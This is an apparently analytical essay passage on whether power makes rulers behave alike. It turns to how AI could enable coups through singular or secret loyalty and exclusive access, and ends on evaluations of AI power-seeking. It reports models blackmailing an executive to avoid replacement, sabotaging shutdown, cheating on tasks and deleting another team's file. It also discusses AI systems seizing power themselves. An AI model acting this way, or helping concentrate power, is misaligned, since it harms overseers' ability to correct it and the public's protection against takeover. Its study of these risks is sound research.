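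## Is the likeness caused by power, or by who seeks it and how it is measured?

Rulers behave alike in some ways. Most appoint loyalists early, and many tighten control after a failed coup. To test whether power causes this likeness whatever a ruler's aims, we would have to compare rulers whose aims differ and then exclude other explanations. Perhaps only people who want total power get near it, or perhaps rulers copy each other. Researchers may also be scoring rulers on the same tactics they are trying to explain. The likeness could also come from traits rulers share as humans, since every ruler so far has been a person with a family, a reputation and a fear of death.

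### Whether rulers' aims differ

*Only In It for Power and Wealth?* (Thorsen, 2020) challenges the view that dictators want only office and wealth. If that view were right, we could not infer from their similar behavior how actors with other aims would behave. The paper uses case studies of Julius Nyerere of Tanzania, Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Pol Pot of Cambodia, along with a dataset built from newspaper obituaries. The published data cover 297 dictators who held power between 1945 and 2008. About 25% of them clearly put policy ahead of power and wealth, and another 44% leaned that way, though many of these were hard to judge.

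So dictators' aims do seem to differ, but obituary writers infer motives partly from behavior. A dictator who lived modestly and then stepped down will look like an idealist, so we can't use the same data to show that idealists are more likely to step down. Some dictators were so constrained that their behavior fitted either motive, which made them hard to classify. We would expect this if constraints make rulers with different aims act alike.

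### Who reaches power, and who keeps it

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 politicians want total power. If 20% of those 100 become dictators, and only 1% of the other 900 do, there will be 20 dictators who wanted total power and 9 who didn't. Power-seekers make up 10% of the politicians but 69% of the dictators. Someone who studied only the dictators might think that holding office had made them want total power.

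Selection can continue after rulers take office. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda found that 93 of their 466 dictators, or 20%, made none of the eight moves toward personal control. Excluding Brezhnev and Sangoulé Lamizana, who led Burkina Faso for 14 years, this group averaged 2.7 years in office. By subtraction, the dictators who made at least one move averaged about ten years.

Restraint may have shortened these rulers' time in office by leaving their rivals strong. Alternatively, they may have fallen before they could act, or their weakness may have both kept them from acting and led to their fall. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda lean toward lack of time and weakness but leave the question open.

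A gap like this would appear even if the moves didn't help rulers stay in office. Suppose half of all rulers will last 2 years and half will last 15, whatever they do. Each has a 70% chance of making a move in the first year and a 10% chance each year after that until they make one. Then 27% of the rulers who last 2 years never make a move, compared with about 7% of those who last 15. Rulers who never made a move would average 4.6 years in office, and the rest would average 9.3.

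Researchers could get closer to an answer by looking only at rulers who survived their first two years and checking whether those who had already made a move lasted longer afterward. Even that wouldn't settle the question, because stronger rulers might be both more willing to act and harder to remove.

Hereditary rulers partly test whether selection explains the likeness, because they owe their position more to birth than to ambition. Bashar al-Asad was pursuing a medical career until his older brother, the intended successor, died in 1994. About 27 of the 166 dictators who began by giving offices to loyalists had mainly hereditary support, so some rulers who didn't have to fight their way to the top also begin this way. But the figures don't show what share of all heirs do so, and heirs grow up watching how their families keep power.

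### Rulers who learn from each other

Copying would make rulers look alike without power having much to do with it. It would also mean that each additional ruler adds less evidence. If the choices of *n* rulers have an average correlation of *r* with each other, they tell us about as much about the average ruler as this many independent cases:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 20 rulers and a correlation of 0.2, that is only about four.

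Counterbalancing is the common tactic of dividing a country's forces into rival organizations so that no group of officers can easily seize power. To look for copying, Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster, in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects*, used data from 1976 to 2005 to test whether governments counterbalance more when similar countries do.

Countries with a history of coups did follow others with such a history. Being a dictatorship made no clear difference once the model included both kinds of similarity. The effect was small. When the measure of rival forces rose by one point among a country's peers, the country's own score rose by about 0.03 points in the short run and, by our calculation from the model's estimates, 0.1 in the long run. For comparison, France scored about 1.7 in 1994 and Russia about 4.6 in 2000.

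Böhmelt and colleagues can't easily tell whether rulers are learning what works or just doing what other rulers do. But rulers without experience of coups have less reason to copy a defense against coups. The rulers who imitate others here are probably copying a response to a danger they already face.

Rulers can also share an adviser. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda cite research by Adam Casey, who found that Soviet sponsorship made it easier for client regimes to adopt methods of preventing coups. If two Soviet clients had similar security services, the similarity might therefore be due more to Moscow's advice than to their rulers' power.

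### When the score guarantees the likeness

The way researchers score personalism could also make rulers look alike. Suppose we simply count how many of the eight tactics in the index each ruler has used. Two rulers who score 4 may share none of them, since each could have used the four that the other didn't, but two rulers who score 7 must share at least six.

There are 70 ways to score 4 out of 8, so if all are equally likely, an observer who knows only the score has about 6.1 bits of uncertainty about which tactics the ruler used. There are 8 ways to score 7, which leaves 3 bits, and only one way to score 8, which leaves none. Rulers would seem to become perfectly predictable at the top of the scale even if they chose their tactics at random. The real index gives the items different weights, but its highest scores still go to rulers who have used nearly all the same tactics.

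The index can also miss rulers who gain control in unusual ways. Lee Kuan Yew dominated Singapore's politics for decades, yet his score was 0, the lowest in the sample. If researchers count such rulers as weak, the group they call powerful will consist mostly of rulers who gained control in the usual ways.

Measurement can't explain all of the likeness, though. The index doesn't require rulers to appoint loyalists before they purge officers or create a new force, but most do.

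A better test would measure power by its results, such as how often a ruler's colleagues reject his proposals. Anwar Sadat's twelve-to-three defeat in his party's executive committee would count as evidence of weakness regardless of whom he had appointed. But few dictatorships publish such votes, and colleagues who fear a ruler may never let a disagreement reach a vote.

### Family, status and fear

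Rulers may also act alike because, like other people, they fear death and prison. Böhmelt and colleagues cite a count of 73 West African leaders between 1960 and 2004, of whom 14 were killed, 17 went into exile and 21 were arrested when they lost power or later. A ruler who feared neither death nor prison would have less reason to stay in office, even if power were just as useful to him.

Family feeling could explain why rulers give jobs to relatives, and attachment to home why they favor the regions where they were born. But relatives also make good guards, because they will probably fall with the ruler. Putting a brother in charge of the secret police is therefore weak evidence of family feeling. A job that does little to protect the ruler, such as running the national orchestra, would be better evidence.

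Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common* lists Russia, China, North Korea, Venezuela and several other countries as personalist dictatorships. Some people see these regimes as strongly left-wing and others as strongly right-wing, but the regimes have much in common. The political scientist Carl Henrik Knutsen says such dictators settle policy with their wives, cousins or a few friends. This suggests ideology matters less than we might think. But the countries are on the list because one person dominates each of them, so they were bound to be alike in some ways.

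### One king in two countries

Leopold II's reign comes close to a natural experiment because he ruled two countries at the same time under very different constraints. He was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909 and personal owner of the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. In Belgium he had to work with a parliament and a cabinet. *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) describes him as an effective, reforming king there. He supported a large public works program in 1886 and an 1889 law that banned work by children under twelve.

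In the Congo, Leopold depended only on the armed men he hired. The men of his police force, the Force Publique, earned low wages plus commissions for meeting rubber quotas, and they tortured, mutilated and killed people who fell short. VoxEU cites historians' estimates that about 10 million people, roughly half the population, died between 1880 and 1920, a period somewhat longer than Leopold's rule.

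Bueno de Mesquita argues that Leopold governed the two countries so differently because he needed broad support in Belgium and almost none in the Congo. To check whether racism could explain the contrast, he compares Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, who took power in the Congo in 1965. Mobutu was Congolese, but he also enriched himself enormously and ruled brutally. His case shows that a ruler can loot the Congo without racism, though it doesn't rule out racism as part of the reason for what Leopold did.

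The contrast is good evidence that constraints matter, but weaker evidence about whether aims do. Bueno de Mesquita is applying selectorate theory, which assumes that all leaders want the same thing. Leopold was the same person under different constraints, so to find out whether aims matter, we would need to compare different people under the same constraints.

Leopold and Mobutu are a little closer to that, but they ruled the same resource-rich country, and Bueno de Mesquita picked them to illustrate a theory. He also names Lee Kuan Yew and Deng Xiaoping as autocrats who seem to have been civic-minded, and Mao Zedong and Fidel Castro as leaders who meant to help the poor but caused great hardship. All four had wide discretion and used it very differently from Leopold.

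A forecaster who knew only Leopold's record in Belgium would have been badly wrong about the Congo. Knowing how long he had searched for a colony, and how much he resented the limits on his power at home, would have helped.

Leopold based his methods partly on the Dutch system in Java, according to New Politics' *Belgium's Colonial Crimes in the Congo*. Others then borrowed from him. *The 'Leopold II' concession system exported to French Congo* describes the Mpoko Company, which worked a concession near Bangui. Belgians held about half its shares, and its director in Africa and first European agents came from Leopold's own domain. Treating the French Congo as independent evidence of what unchecked rulers do would therefore count much of the same system twice.

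### Background, ideology and origin

If near-total power makes people act alike, a ruler's background should matter less as he approaches it. Cheung tested whether background affected the tactics of 193 authoritarian leaders between 1966 and 2001. At any given time, career politicians were about a third less likely than other leaders to move to a more disruptive set of tactics. Military service made no clear difference.

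The gap seems to come mainly from one of the last steps, when a ruler who has already taken top posts for himself or his relatives also begins to create parties or paramilitary forces. Career politicians were about 53% less likely to take this step, which is the opposite of what we would expect if power erased personal differences. But the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 76%.

Leaders with different backgrounds can also have the same aims. Career politicians may want as much power as anyone but be better at judging when their allies will rebel, or they may rise through strong parties that can stop them. Cheung also cites a study by Araya, who found that leaders with dominant personalities or less political experience were more likely to try to escape term limits.

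Comparisons by ideology are just as hard to interpret. *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), by Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, argues that regimes born in violent social revolutions attack powerful interests early on, which often provokes a war. Those that survive tend to have united leaders, a loyal army and few organized rivals. This happened under communists in China and Vietnam and under Islamists in Iran, so very different aims can lead to similar institutions.

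However, a ruler who cared only about safety would probably not have provoked so many enemies. Ideology seems to have shaped what these regimes did first, and the danger that followed made them more alike. In many of them, a party or group also kept power, so they aren't simply cases of personal rule.

How rulers came to power affects their constraints as well as their aims. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda report that rulers of rebel regimes are unlikely to make power grabs. Rebels may care unusually deeply about a cause, since few people would risk years of war just to live comfortably in office. But they also take office alongside armed comrades who could remove them. In *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, Sudduth argues that leaders who overthrow an entire regime with a strong and loyal coalition are harder to remove by force, because they have already shown how strong they are. So if rebels behave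 differently from other rulers, we can't tell whether their aims or their allies are responsible.

### Rulers who gave up power

Some rulers leave when they could have stayed. In the obituary data, 7% of dictators stepped down entirely by choice. Another 22% left partly by choice, for example by accepting an election defeat they could probably have overturned by force. The military rulers Pedro Aramburu of Argentina and Phaedon Gizikis of Greece handed power to elected civilians.

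Autocrats can also stay safe by leaving office. Tanaka argues in *Retirement Planning for Dictators* that those who hold competitive elections receive open or tacit assurances that they can retire in peace, while those who refuse are more likely to be removed violently. Leaving is also not always final. *Why We Elect Former Dictators and Their Children* (2026) reports that former dictators or their children have won the top office in about a fifth of new democracies since the mid-1970s.

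The best-known voluntary departures were also less complete than they look. Nyerere gave up Tanzania's presidency in 1985 but led the ruling party for another five years. Lee stepped down as prime minister in 1990 but stayed in the cabinet until 2011.

These cases rule out the claim that everyone who has great power tries to keep it. They count less against Tarsney's weaker claim that agents with many different goals will find near-total power attractive, because he allows for agents who expect to do well without it. After 25 years of building the Singapore he wanted, Lee may have had little more to gain from remaining prime minister.

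### Sorting the regularities by cause

One way to sort these patterns is to ask what would make each disappear. If rulers would stop doing something once nobody could rebel, they probably do it because they depend on other people. If only someone with relatives or a fear of death would do it, human needs are the better explanation.

| Regularity | Most likely cause | Support for this |
|---|---|---|
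| Tightening control after a failed coup | Dependence on people who could rebel | Fairly strong, because the timing follows changes in the danger and the opportunity |
| Appointing loyalists early | Dependence on people who could rebel | Moderate, because elected leaders do it too and ambitious people may be more likely to reach office |
| Creating rival security forces | Dependence, with some imitation | Moderate for dependence; imitation is detectable but small |
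| Similar rubber concessions in the two Congos | Imitation | Strong, but for a single case |
| Favoring the home region | Human attachments | Moderate, because the region that benefits changes with the ruler |
| Giving posts to relatives | Human attachments and dependence | Weak, because relatives are also useful guards |
| Building a personality cult | Desire for status, and officials' fear | Weak, because few studies separate the two |
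| Staying in office as long as possible | Usefulness of power, and fear of punishment | Weak, because both predict the same behavior |
| Gathering more power after defeating rivals | Usefulness of power | Weak, because such rulers may still feel threatened |

The general usefulness of power has the least support of these causes, mainly because human rulers rarely allow us to test it separately from other motives. Saddam Hussein kept creating new forces even after defeating his rivals, but he had several possible reasons for doing so. To separate such motives, we would need to observe an actor that nobody could overthrow or punish, that had no family or fear of death, and that hadn't competed for its position. We would also need to know its goals in advance and compare it with similar actors that had different goals.

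## What changes when AI replaces the people a ruler depends on

Fear of people who could rebel explains more of rulers' shared behavior than any other cause in the historical record. This explanation works because every ruler so far has needed soldiers, officials and workers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could end that need, so that one person or a small group could stage a coup using AI systems in place of human supporters.

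When someone refuses a ruler's order, the refusal can warn the public even if it doesn't stop the ruler. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than do it. A third official carried out the order, but the public learned that the first two had refused. An AI system that simply obeyed would have given no such warning.

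Davidson and his co-authors consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as strategic planning, weapons development and cyberattacks, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers. They don't say how many leaders would want to use it to seize power. They think that in the most plausible cases, the leader starts out wanting something more modest.

### Three ways to need fewer people

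They identify three conditions that would make such a coup more likely:

- *Singular loyalty*: AI systems in the army or government obey one leader. For example, developers might train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The robots might then carry out an illegal order.
- *Secret loyalty*: an AI system seems to serve an institution but works for someone else, like a spy. An executive whose AI systems build the next generation could have them pass the loyalty on.
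- *Exclusive access*: a few people control AI far more capable than anyone else's, perhaps because one company or government project has pulled ahead.

Exclusive access could also help with an ordinary coup. In Singh's account, officers join whichever side they expect to win. If most of them took advice from the same AI system, whoever controlled it could tell them all at the same time that the coup had already succeeded.

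Replacing many people with copies of one AI system can also make it more likely that everyone a ruler needs will obey. Suppose a coup needs ten army units, and each commander has an independent 80% chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If copies of one system run the units instead, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so the chance that all ten obey is about 80%. This example exaggerates the contrast, because human commanders watch each other and don't decide independently, but it shows why many separate people are a better safeguard than many copies of one system.

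In this example, an outsider's uncertainty about the outcome rises from 0.49 bits to 0.72, because failure was previously very likely. The plotter may know much more than the outsider. A general who sounds out other officers risks exposure, while someone with private access to the AI system could test whether it would obey before committing. Plotters who can test their forces first should fail less often than plotters do now, when half fail. Developers could make such tests risky by recording how people use their systems and having several reviewers check the records, as Davidson and colleagues recommend.

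### Which of rulers' habits would survive

Nobody has yet ruled with AI in place of human supporters, so the expectations below are inferences from why rulers do these things now.

| What rulers do now | What should happen as AI replaces people | What would count against this |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint loyalists | Fewer posts matter, mainly those that control AI systems | Rulers with automated forces still fill the whole army and civil service with friends |
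| Move officials between posts | Becomes rarer, because AI systems have no personal followings to break up | Automated ministries reshuffle their remaining officials as often as before |
| Buy support | Payments to officers and party elites fall | Payments stay the same for years after automation |
| Create rival security forces | Continues, using AI systems from separate suppliers | Rulers who fear a coup rely on a single system |
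| Take power in small steps | Steps become fewer and larger | Rulers with automated forces take as long as other rulers |
| Control the forces that enforce decisions | Continues, as control of computing power, AI models and their instructions | Rulers leave these to independent people and stay secure for years |

The expectation about buying support follows from selectorate theory, in which a leader who needs fewer supporters can keep more revenue. The same reasoning may extend to ordinary citizens. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud argues that liberal democracy emerged because states needed educated, free citizens to compete with other states. A government that relies on machines for revenue and soldiers has less reason to keep its citizens content.

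The last row is the safest inference. Anyone who can redirect the soldiers or machines that enforce a ruler's decisions can also stop the ruler. A ruler who would once have promoted loyal officers should therefore want loyal people to control the data centers and the instructions that determine whom AI systems obey. An observer looking for early signs of personal rule would have to watch who can change those instructions, as well as who commands the palace guard.

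### Whether the path to personal rule gets shorter

In the earlier example of Svolik's model, the ruler had a 34% chance of getting away with the three small power grabs that would leave his allies too weak to rebel. Suppose that replacing the palace guard with robots would weaken the allies as much in one step. If that step has a 70% chance of going unnoticed, the ruler is about twice as likely to escape the allies' control.

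But allies are more likely to notice a large step. If the robots have only a 30% chance of escaping notice, the three small grabs are still slightly safer. Automation therefore shortens the path only if allies miss it or don't recognize it as a power grab. Davidson and his co-authors expect military competition to push states toward automation anyway, so allies might not see a robot guard as a power grab if the ruler presents it as a way to keep up with a foreign rival.

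Allies who do foresee their replacement may act sooner. When they valued their hold over the ruler at 5, they would rebel if their chance of success was above 50%. If they expect automation to end that hold for good and value it at 11, they will rebel at any chance above 30%. The early stage of automation could therefore be unusually dangerous for a ruler, with more coups and purges meant to prevent them. If elites stayed passive while a personal ruler automated the army, that would count against this prediction.

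The people a plotter needs at the start have a similar reason to hold back. Davidson and colleagues point out that a successful coup leader could later replace even close allies with AI systems. Supporters who expect this may refuse to help. Similarly, the Beria figure in Acemoglu's model won't join the three weaker people against Stalin, because they would eliminate him next.

These inferences suggest that the timing of a seizure of power would be harder to predict, because there would be fewer steps toward control and observers would have less time to notice a pattern. But the outcome could become easier to predict, because plotters would have fewer people to persuade and could test their forces in advance.

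### People, rivals and machines that might not obey

As long as engineers train AI systems and companies run the data centers, a ruler who uses AI still depends on people who can refuse. Stead and Hobbs call a recent dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War a warning shot for the risks of concentrated power in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. The dispute also shows that a supplier can disagree with a government. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* lists the possibility that power will stay distributed by default among the arguments against working on the problem.

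Davidson and his co-authors accept part of this objection. They don't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, and they think the army's systems in particular will face heavy scrutiny. But they worry that scrutiny will weaken in a war or an emergency, and that AI companies will replace their own engineers early on. If they are right, the people who build AI will be an important check at first but a weaker one as AI takes over more of their work.

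Another objection is that a ruler's opponents will have AI too. Davidson and his co-authors agree that the danger is much greater if one project is far ahead of the rest, because systems from different developers could monitor each other if they were more evenly matched. However, good AI doesn't help opponents much if only the ruler's AI commands weapons. A parliament with excellent AI lawyers still needs someone to enforce its decisions. South Korea's lawmakers could vote down martial law partly because soldiers were reluctant to attack the crowds outside, and robots might not have shown that reluctance.

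A ruler who relies on AI also needs it to obey. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. It argues that these states depend on virtues such as loyalty and sacrifice, which machines can only simulate, and that automation will leave them with more unemployed and disaffected citizens. The loyalty argument seems weak, because a ruler needs obedience rather than sincerity, and many human courtiers have also faked loyalty. The paper raises a more serious concern that AI systems may develop in ways no regime can predict or punish.

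Davidson and his co-authors share that worry. An AI system with hidden goals of its own might help someone take power and then seize it for itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that a dictator could use robot soldiers and police to crush uprisings, but also says that insiders or hackers could take over an automated army. A ruler whose forces are secretly loyal to the company that built them can still be removed, now by that company, so his power isn't unchecked by the definition used here, even if he thinks it is.

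Someone who uses AI to concentrate power therefore won't necessarily keep it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about catastrophe more generally. Concentrated power alone doesn't show that people will be permanently disempowered, and anyone who predicts that outcome has to explain why the usual ways of correcting an abuse of power would fail.

### How governments use AI now

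The best evidence on AI in an existing autocracy comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of local unrest with government contracts for facial recognition. They used 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. After unrest, local governments bought more facial-recognition AI, and these purchases reduced later unrest. The firms that won the contracts then developed more new products for both the government and private customers, so Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other.

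Unrest, like a failed coup, is a visible threat that helps an observer predict when the government will tighten control. But facial recognition mainly protects a regime from the public, and insiders have removed far more dictators than the public has. Identifying protesters does not stop a disloyal general, and the police still have to make the arrests. The study therefore shows that AI can strengthen an autocracy, but not that it can replace the people an autocrat depends on.

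Elected governments use similar tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China and finds features that enable authoritarianism in both democracies and autocracies. Systems that the executive runs centrally, especially in the army and security services, often escape formal oversight. So many organizations share responsibility for more fragmented systems that it is hard to hold any of them to account.

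The six cases suggest that observers shouldn't judge the danger only by whether a country holds elections, though they can't show how common these problems are. The comparison also shows that developers, administrators and users all make choices that help AI serve authoritarian ends, so for now many people can still choose differently.

### Whether the ruler's aims would matter more

A ruler who no longer has to satisfy allies can act more on his own wishes. AI could also help him carry them out, even in the poorest countries, where Jones and Olken suspect the state is too weak to do what rulers want. Davidson and his co-authors expect cheap AI labor to let governments use legal powers they now lack the staff to exercise. If so, countries whose rulers have different aims could differ much more than they could today.

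*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests another reason why aims would matter more. It argues that people with very different values agree on goods such as health and wealth largely because these serve many purposes. Once people have as much of these goods as they can use, they will turn to what they value for its own sake, and they disagree about that. Their choices may therefore differ much more than they did when they had less.

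If so, instrumental convergence would stop helping an observer once a ruler had all the money, information and loyal forces he could use.

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI* (artificial superintelligence) is more optimistic, and argues that past rulers are only a loose guide because none of them was ever secure. Leopold II's agents brutalized people in the Congo to get rubber, but a ruler with superintelligent machines wouldn't need anyone's labor and could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself. His treatment of his subjects would depend entirely on what he wanted. The essay puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90% to 99%, on the grounds that most people would become kinder over decades of safety and honest AI advice.

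If that is right, a ruler's initial aims would matter a lot at first and less later, as different rulers came to want similar things. The essay predicts that most rulers would come to care about everyone's welfare in a broadly libertarian way, while keeping some resources for their own projects. A reply in the companion discussion, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, criticizes this prediction as far too specific.

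Forethought also doubts that advice and wealth would make rulers' aims converge. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is wrong. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away only about $50 billion a year, equal to 6% of that income. This suggests that having more than enough doesn't automatically make people generous, but it is weak evidence about a secure ruler, since billionaires still compete with each other and some plan to give more later.

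The kind of person who takes power matters too. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson agrees that a ruler with secure power has fewer practical reasons to be cruel. But people differ enormously in how kind they are, and those willing to seize power are more likely to be self-obsessed, vengeful or sadistic. Davidson leans toward thinking that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover. Some commenters on *AI-enabled coups*, a post about the report, argue the opposite. People who have thought hard about this disagree on whether the result would be close to ideal or worse than an AI takeover, so an observer who knows nothing about the particular ruler should be very uncertain.

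The number of people who share power also affects how well an observer can forecast its use. Suppose 30% of possible rulers would spend most of their resources on other people's welfare and the rest would spend them on themselves. With a single ruler, the observer faces 0.88 bits of uncertainty about which kind is in charge. If a hundred people chosen at random each control an equal share, about 30 of the shares, and usually between 21 and 39, will go to other people's welfare. This assumes that they choose independently and don't fight. But *The value of moral diversity* points out that the members of a small group that seizes power would probably have similar backgrounds. Their choices would then be closer to those of one person.

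That essay also warns that a lone ruler might hear only from yes-men and flattering AI systems. An observer who knew exactly what such a ruler wanted could still be wrong about what he would do, because he might act on false information, as Mao did with the harvest reports. An honest AI adviser would remove this source of surprise, but only if the ruler wanted to hear the truth.

AI might also let a ruler's aims outlast him. Davidson and colleagues suggest that coup leaders could stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems preserve and pursue their goals. Suppose a country would normally have ten rulers in a century, each independently choosing one of four equally likely policies. An observer at the start would face 2 bits of uncertainty about each ruler, or 20 bits in all. If the first ruler's AI systems kept his policy in place all century, the total would be 2 bits. The century would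 be more predictable overall, but the observer still couldn't foresee the first ruler's choice, which would set policy for all of it.

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI* argues that a secure ruler would probably not commit to one path in this way, because doing so would mean giving up the freedom to choose another. Without that commitment, an observer would have to forecast how one person's wishes might change over a very long reign.

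## What AI systems do when offered more power

Researchers can give an AI system a goal, put it in a test situation, and repeat the test with another goal or another system. They can't repeat a human ruler's career with different aims. Rulers may also seek power to promote relatives or avoid prison, reasons that don't apply to AI systems. Tests of AI systems could therefore help show whether power attracts actors simply because it is useful, which the record of human rulers can't show. The tests so far offer only small amounts of power, such as access to a file, more time before shutdown, or an advantage in a game.

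### A benchmark for instrumental behavior

InstrumentalEval, which Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025, is a set of 76 written scenarios for testing language models. In each scenario, the model receives a task, such as organizing a climate conference or managing a small team, and describes how it would proceed. The scenarios cover six kinds of behavior, including avoiding shutdown, self-replication and deceiving people. Another AI model scores each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as instrumental behavior.

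Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used these scenarios to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. They used the checkpoints its developers had released, which are copies of the model saved at different stages. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then to favor preferred answers over worse ones. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for solving problems whose answers a program can check. Because this last stage rewards results, we might expect a model to learn generally useful strategies there, such as gaining resources.

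The share of instrumental answers rose from 25.0% after the first stage to 38.2% after the second, and reached 46.1% early in reinforcement learning. It then fell to 11.8% in the finished model. In a larger version of the model, the share also fell overall, from 35.5% to 22.4%, but Alparslan and colleagues didn't test the stages in between.

The final drop is better supported than the peak. The checkpoints just before and after the peak scored 34.2% and 38.2%, so part of the peak may be chance. GPT-4o, the main judge, also agreed with Gemini 2.0 Flash on only 55.3% of answers at the peak, compared with 68.75% on average. Two judges who each flagged 46% of answers at random would agree about half the time.

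The uncertainty about whether a random scenario would produce an instrumental answer was 0.81 bits after the first stage, almost exactly 1 bit at the peak, and 0.52 bits at the end. The finished model was the easiest to predict, but only because it seldom showed the behavior that instrumental convergence predicts. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct math and code give a model little reason to gather resources or deceive anyone. This supports Thorstad's view that what an AI system pursues depends heavily on its training.

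The larger version gave more instrumental answers than the smaller one both before and after reinforcement learning, so these results don't show that more capable models are safer. The scenarios also measure what a model writes about a situation, which may differ from what it would do, and some prompts come close to asking for hidden tactics.

### Blackmail and shutdown

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers as email assistants at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Models from every developer took harmful actions in at least some tests, including blackmail and leaking company secrets, according to passages reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Anthropic wrote at the time that it knew of no such case in real use.

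The researchers varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal and whether the model faced replacement. Either condition alone led some models to cause harm. When the company supported the model's goal and had no plan to replace it, the models did their work normally.

In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose blackmail in 96% of runs, even though rival companies had built them. We would expect this if models use harmful means whenever those means protect a goal. But these comparisons mainly changed whether the goal was in danger rather than the goal itself. A more direct test of instrumental convergence would give models dozens of unrelated goals and check whether they still chose the same means.

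Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of problems to solve and told them to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown to finish the problems. In a later test, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that the sabotage mostly stopped once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the models were probably resolving an unclear instruction in different ways and had no stable goal of surviving.

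If a model disables its off switch because it misunderstood its instructions, the behavior should be easier to prevent, since clearer instructions take little effort to write. But the misunderstanding can still lead to harm, and instructions in real workplaces are often unclear.

### Whether the tests show what they seem to show

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers hoped for a breakthrough, relied on striking anecdotes and unknowingly prompted the signs they wanted to see. Summerfield and colleagues think some research on AI "scheming", the secret pursuit of goals that people don't want, repeats these mistakes, but they don't claim that scheming is impossible.

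Critics object that many studies lack a proper comparison. Nobody would be alarmed if a model switched between recommending two desserts after being told to recommend one and also told that the other was better. A model that switches between finishing its task and obeying a shutdown order may be doing the same thing in a more frightening scenario.

They also point out that the blackmail scenario put heavy pressure on the model and closed off other ways to reach its goal, so the 96% figure is weak evidence of how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. They compare models to actors, who can play a gangster convincingly without becoming more likely to commit crimes.

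One reply is that a contrived test can still show that a behavior is possible. An earlier report of a model hiding its insider trading made only that claim. Even if a model is like an actor playing a villain, it can do real damage if it has access to real email and bank accounts. Its behavior would then depend on the role it thought it was playing, which outsiders might find hard to judge.

Some later studies also avoid several of the problems that Summerfield and colleagues identified. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* measured how often models broke the rules of cybersecurity tests without being prompted to. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, preregistered 17 experiments and used control groups. Both found a lot of cheating, but neither tested whether a model would try to take control of anything large.

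### Nuclear crisis games

Games between AI models come closer to the choices that rulers face. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

The models were alike in some important ways. At least one side made nuclear threats or sent similar signals in every game, and both did in 95% of games. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, from a minor one to complete surrender, but none chose any in about 650 decisions. Even when losing badly, a model would at most become less aggressive.

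The models also had distinct styles. Claude was usually honest when little was at stake and then escalated further than it had announced, but it never chose all-out nuclear war. Gemini was erratic and was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, using tactical nuclear weapons in one out of six, but it used them in all eight games with a deadline.

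In a game where models could use tactical nuclear weapons, knowing which model was playing only slightly lowers an observer's uncertainty about whether it would use them, from about 0.79 bits to 0.76. For GPT-5.2, knowing whether there was a deadline lowers that uncertainty from 0.94 bits to 0.28. In this case, a forecaster would learn much more from the situation than from the model's name.

We shouldn't rely too much on these figures, because each model played only 14 sides and the games with deadlines also had different storylines. Payne told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable, which probably affected how they played. The games do show that models can all refuse to give ground and still differ in how far they will go. But every player had a rival who could retaliate, so the games can't show what a model would do with unchecked power.

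### Why the choice of model matters so much

Data on cheating at assigned work are better for comparing current models than data on power-seeking, though the two behaviors differ. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the other extreme, cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

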